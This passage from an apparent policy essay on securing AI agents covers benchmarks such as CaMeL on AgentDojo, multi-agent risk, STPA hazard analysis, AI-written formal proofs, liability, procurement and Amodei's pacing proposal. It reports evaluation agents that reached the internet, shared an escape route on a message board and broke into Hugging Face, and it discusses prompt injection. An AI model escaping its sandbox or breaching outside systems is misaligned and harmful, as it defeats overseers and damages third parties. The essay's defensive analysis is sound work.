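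### Benchmarks drawn from real work

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn. How well it would do at a company depends on how many of the company's tasks need a new plan midway. Six AgentDojo tasks do, and if CaMeL failed all six, it completed 82% of the rest. At that rate, and assuming it fails every task that needs a new plan, CaMeL would complete 41% of the company's tasks if half need one and 74% if a tenth do.

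Agent makers could estimate this share from their logs, but outside researchers can't. A benchmark built from a sample of real tasks, with private details replaced, would let a buyer make this calculation before choosing a design. The benchmark should also let agents ask for confirmation, as they do in products, and count those interruptions against them.

### Groups of agents

Most tests put one agent against one attack, so they miss the added risk when many agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did in July. If each agent has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% in a batch of 100 agents and 63% in a batch of 10,000. Once one agent posts its route on a shared message board, all the others have it.

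Researchers could measure how far a discovery spreads by planting one compromised agent in a group, then varying what the agents share and how the harness labels messages from other agents. Builders could use the results to set a maximum batch size and decide whether agents may share a file store. At present the safe choice is to share nothing, which gives up most of the benefit of running agents as a team.

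### Looking for hazards in the whole system

The Five Eyes agencies recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT. Leveson and Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or apply it for too short or too long a time. Finally, they work out what could lead a controller to make each mistake.

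In OpenAI's evaluations, withholding the command "stop the run" is dangerous if agents are using a shared service to contact each other. Staff withheld it on June 27, although they had seen the agents' message board. An analyst who asked how that could happen might have proposed a rule to pause the run whenever agents contact each other. A penetration test of the package store would probably have found flaws in the store, but it would not have produced that rule.

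STPA has a weakness with agents, which can create connections that nobody drew in the diagram, as OpenAI's did in the package store. A useful study would measure whether teams that use STPA on an agent find hazards that ordinary threat modelling misses, and how many hours this takes. If STPA found few extra hazards, a small company could skip it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Ordinary code has to enforce the rules a designer chooses, and code has bugs. Formal verification checks whether a program has a given property for every possible input. An engineer states the property mathematically, a person or a model writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step.

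Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for nearly everyone. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of C, but verifying it took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof. Proofcraft (2026), the company that extends those proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. The proof shows that, under stated assumptions, the kernel stops a program from learning information without authorisation.

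Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that feeds varied input to a library and checks for crashes. Because each test already defines what must never happen, the team didn't have to work out a specification for each library. They restated 239 of these tests as claims about every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq's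 core checked them.

Even for tiny inputs, testing can cover far less than a proof. There are about 18 billion billion possible eight-byte inputs, and a fuzzer that tried a million every second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

A model that makes things up is less dangerous when it writes proofs than elsewhere. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the model try again. The output is too long for a person to check by reading. The total in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, works out to about 750,000 lines per fuzz test, more than seven times the length of the original seL4 proof.

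The guarantee is precise, and narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests:

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The 239 tested entry points | Functions that those tests never reach |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that trigger none of these |
| One thread and a fixed amount of memory | Several threads running at once |
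| Programs compiled for RISC-V chips | Versions compiled for other chips |
| A mathematical model of Linux | Any way in which real Linux differs from the model |

An image decoder that turned every photograph black could satisfy all of this. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched version, so users aren't protected until they install it. Most servers and laptops also run on x86 or Arm chips, so the program on a user's machine is seldom the one the proof covers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete x86 Linux program.

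These limits also affect the comparison with seL4. EconoTimes reports that the project took a few weeks. If all fifteen named authors had worked on it full-time for a month, that would be about 1.25 person-years for 123 libraries, compared with 20 for the seL4 kernel. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a far stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash. The estimate also leaves out the computing and any earlier work on the tools. AI has clearly reduced the effort that proofs require by a large factor, but these figures can't show how large.

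Google pursued a stronger property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes agents that proved security properties of the Signal protocol, such as authentication, in the unmodified machine code of its main implementation. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. If one of those lines is wrong, the software can be insecure even though the proof is valid.

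Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, expects the trouble to come from specifications. Readers used to assume that a verified program had a worthwhile specification because its developers had spent years on it and staked their reputations. That assumption fails when a model can produce millions of lines of proof. He wants people to name the properties proved and the parts taken on trust instead of calling software "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that specification has become the bottleneck. They have a commercial interest, since their company sells help with specification, but Google's 26,000 trusted lines support their argument.

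### What proofs could do for agents

None of the 123 proofs concerns prompt injection, and a document reader that never crashes will still pass an attacker's hidden instructions to the model unchanged.

Proofs could do more for the code around the model. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and an ordinary company could do that analysis if proofs took little effort. The company might prove, for example, that the harness never sends an email to an address outside the approved list, whatever text the model produces. It could then stop testing the enforcement code with ever more attacks and spend the time on the list. The list would still need care, because such a proof would have remained valid for Salesforce's Agentforce even after a domain on its approved list expired.

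Proving that every action passes through the monitor is harder, because a harness has many ways to act. Less ambitious uses of formal methods are already helping. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model describe Anthropic's toolkit for building agents in formal terms, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. They add that such a run finds bugs but doesn't prove the code correct.

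*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders pay to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with definite plans for getting the verified versions adopted, and pay for tools that fit into developers' normal work. A shared, verified monitor for agents would match that description.

### Fixed shares of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal covered far more than security, and there was no penalty for ignoring it. It is attractive because no company would fall behind by spending this share if all its competitors had to do the same.

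In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on controlling future AI. After OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that the team had never received the promised computing power, citing people familiar with the matter.

An audited legal requirement would be harder to ignore, but the company would still decide what counts as safety, and it could count much of its existing budget without changing its work. Spending a third of a large budget on safety would also raise the pay of the few existing specialists before it increased their number. A smaller requirement tied to particular tasks, such as having outside testers attack every new agent before release, would be easier to check.

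### Liability and insurance

Liability deals with losses that fall on other people. The EU has gone furthest, with a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them or destroys their private files, and they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover companies' business losses, so Hugging Face would have received nothing under it.

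To win an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer took less care than it should have, which requires a standard to compare against. A court can judge a sandbox against what competent engineers have done for years, but it would have much less to go on for prompt injection, since even careful companies fail to prevent it. A published adaptive test would give judges something better to rely on than the testimony of two opposing experts.

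Insurers could use such a test to set premiums. In the Gordon-Loeb example, the larger security budget costs $391,000 more and lowers the expected loss by $874,000. An insurer that covered the whole loss and could verify the improvement could lower the premium by $874,000, so the company would save more than it spent. A company liable for only a fifth of the loss would save too little on its premium to justify the larger budget. An insurer that can't tell good protection from bad will charge careful and careless companies the same, so the premium gives neither a reason to spend more on security.

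Insurance depends on liability and measurement, and it can't replace either. Insurers also need losses to be mostly independent of each other, but one flaw in a popular agent could produce a thousand claims in a week. Insurers may respond by excluding AI from their policies.

### Purchasing rules

A large customer can ask for security without waiting for a new law. CISA and the FBI encouraged this in their *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), which lists questions for buyers to ask software makers. A government department buying an agent could require that the sandbox is on by default, that the agent can't edit its own logs, and that the maker supplies attack success rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts for the exact version on sale. A tester can check the first two requirements in an afternoon.

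This proposal directly addresses the problem that buyers can't see what they are paying for, and it is probably the quickest of these to put into effect. Other customers would benefit too, because makers seldom want to maintain a separate insecure version. The proposal can't cover software that nobody sells, such as OpenClaw in its early months, or agents that a developer runs inside its own laboratory.

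### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Every proposal so far tries to speed up security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to slow capability development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that prevention needs time to keep up.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with an outline for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. The government could block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

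The waiting period would do little against prompt injection. Ninety days is a tenth of the time between the naming of the problem and the publication of CaMeL. The wait also applies to building models, so a company could keep connecting existing agents to more tools during it.

A wait could help more with containment, where the knowledge exists and people need time to apply it. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by May 26, and they broke into Hugging Face 46 days later. A 60-day wait would have given staff enough time to find and close the agents' route to the internet, but only if they used the time for that. An embedded evaluator might have made them more likely to do so, for instance by objecting when staff let the run continue on June 27.

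Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Karpf, who had made a related criticism of the September essay, wants regulation and agrees that competition makes the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects instead to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public.

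Their suspicion is fair, since a slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead and audit costs burden smaller rivals most. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, which makes a race less likely but would also be expected if the rules suited incumbents. But a motive doesn't show that a measure is useless. Legislators could keep the embedded evaluators and remove much of the conflict of interest by having a public body choose and pay them. They could also set a threshold that exempts small developers. The speed limit is harder to defend against the objection, because somebody has to decide which model counts as much stronger, and the leading developers know most about that.

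Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That claim is weak when applied to security, as the July break-in showed.

### Should money wait for better tests?

A sceptic can make a good case against spending more on security now. If a company had doubled its budget for the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, a capable attacker could still have got past them, and the company might have given its agents more access because it felt safe. On this view, funders should wait until there is a test that distinguishes good defences from bad ones.

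The argument for delaying security spending until better tests exist applies only to products whose sole evidence is a fixed benchmark. Companies can spend on permission limits and monitoring now, because they don't need a new benchmark to know that an agent without permission to send email can't forward the inbox, or that a monitor must be on to catch anything. Waiting is also risky, because businesses will keep deploying agents while researchers debate how to test them.

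Tests cost money too. One small trial needed only a single processor, but a test that stays ahead of attackers needs skilled people to write new attacks every few months, and the companies that employ the most such people also sell the agents. A public funder could pay for both defences and the attacks that test them by offering a prize, as DARPA did for automatic repair. The prize could go to the first defence that keeps nearly all of an agent's usefulness on open-ended tasks and survives three months of attacks by paid testers who have its source code. If nobody won, the funder would keep the prize money and the testers would publish their attacks.
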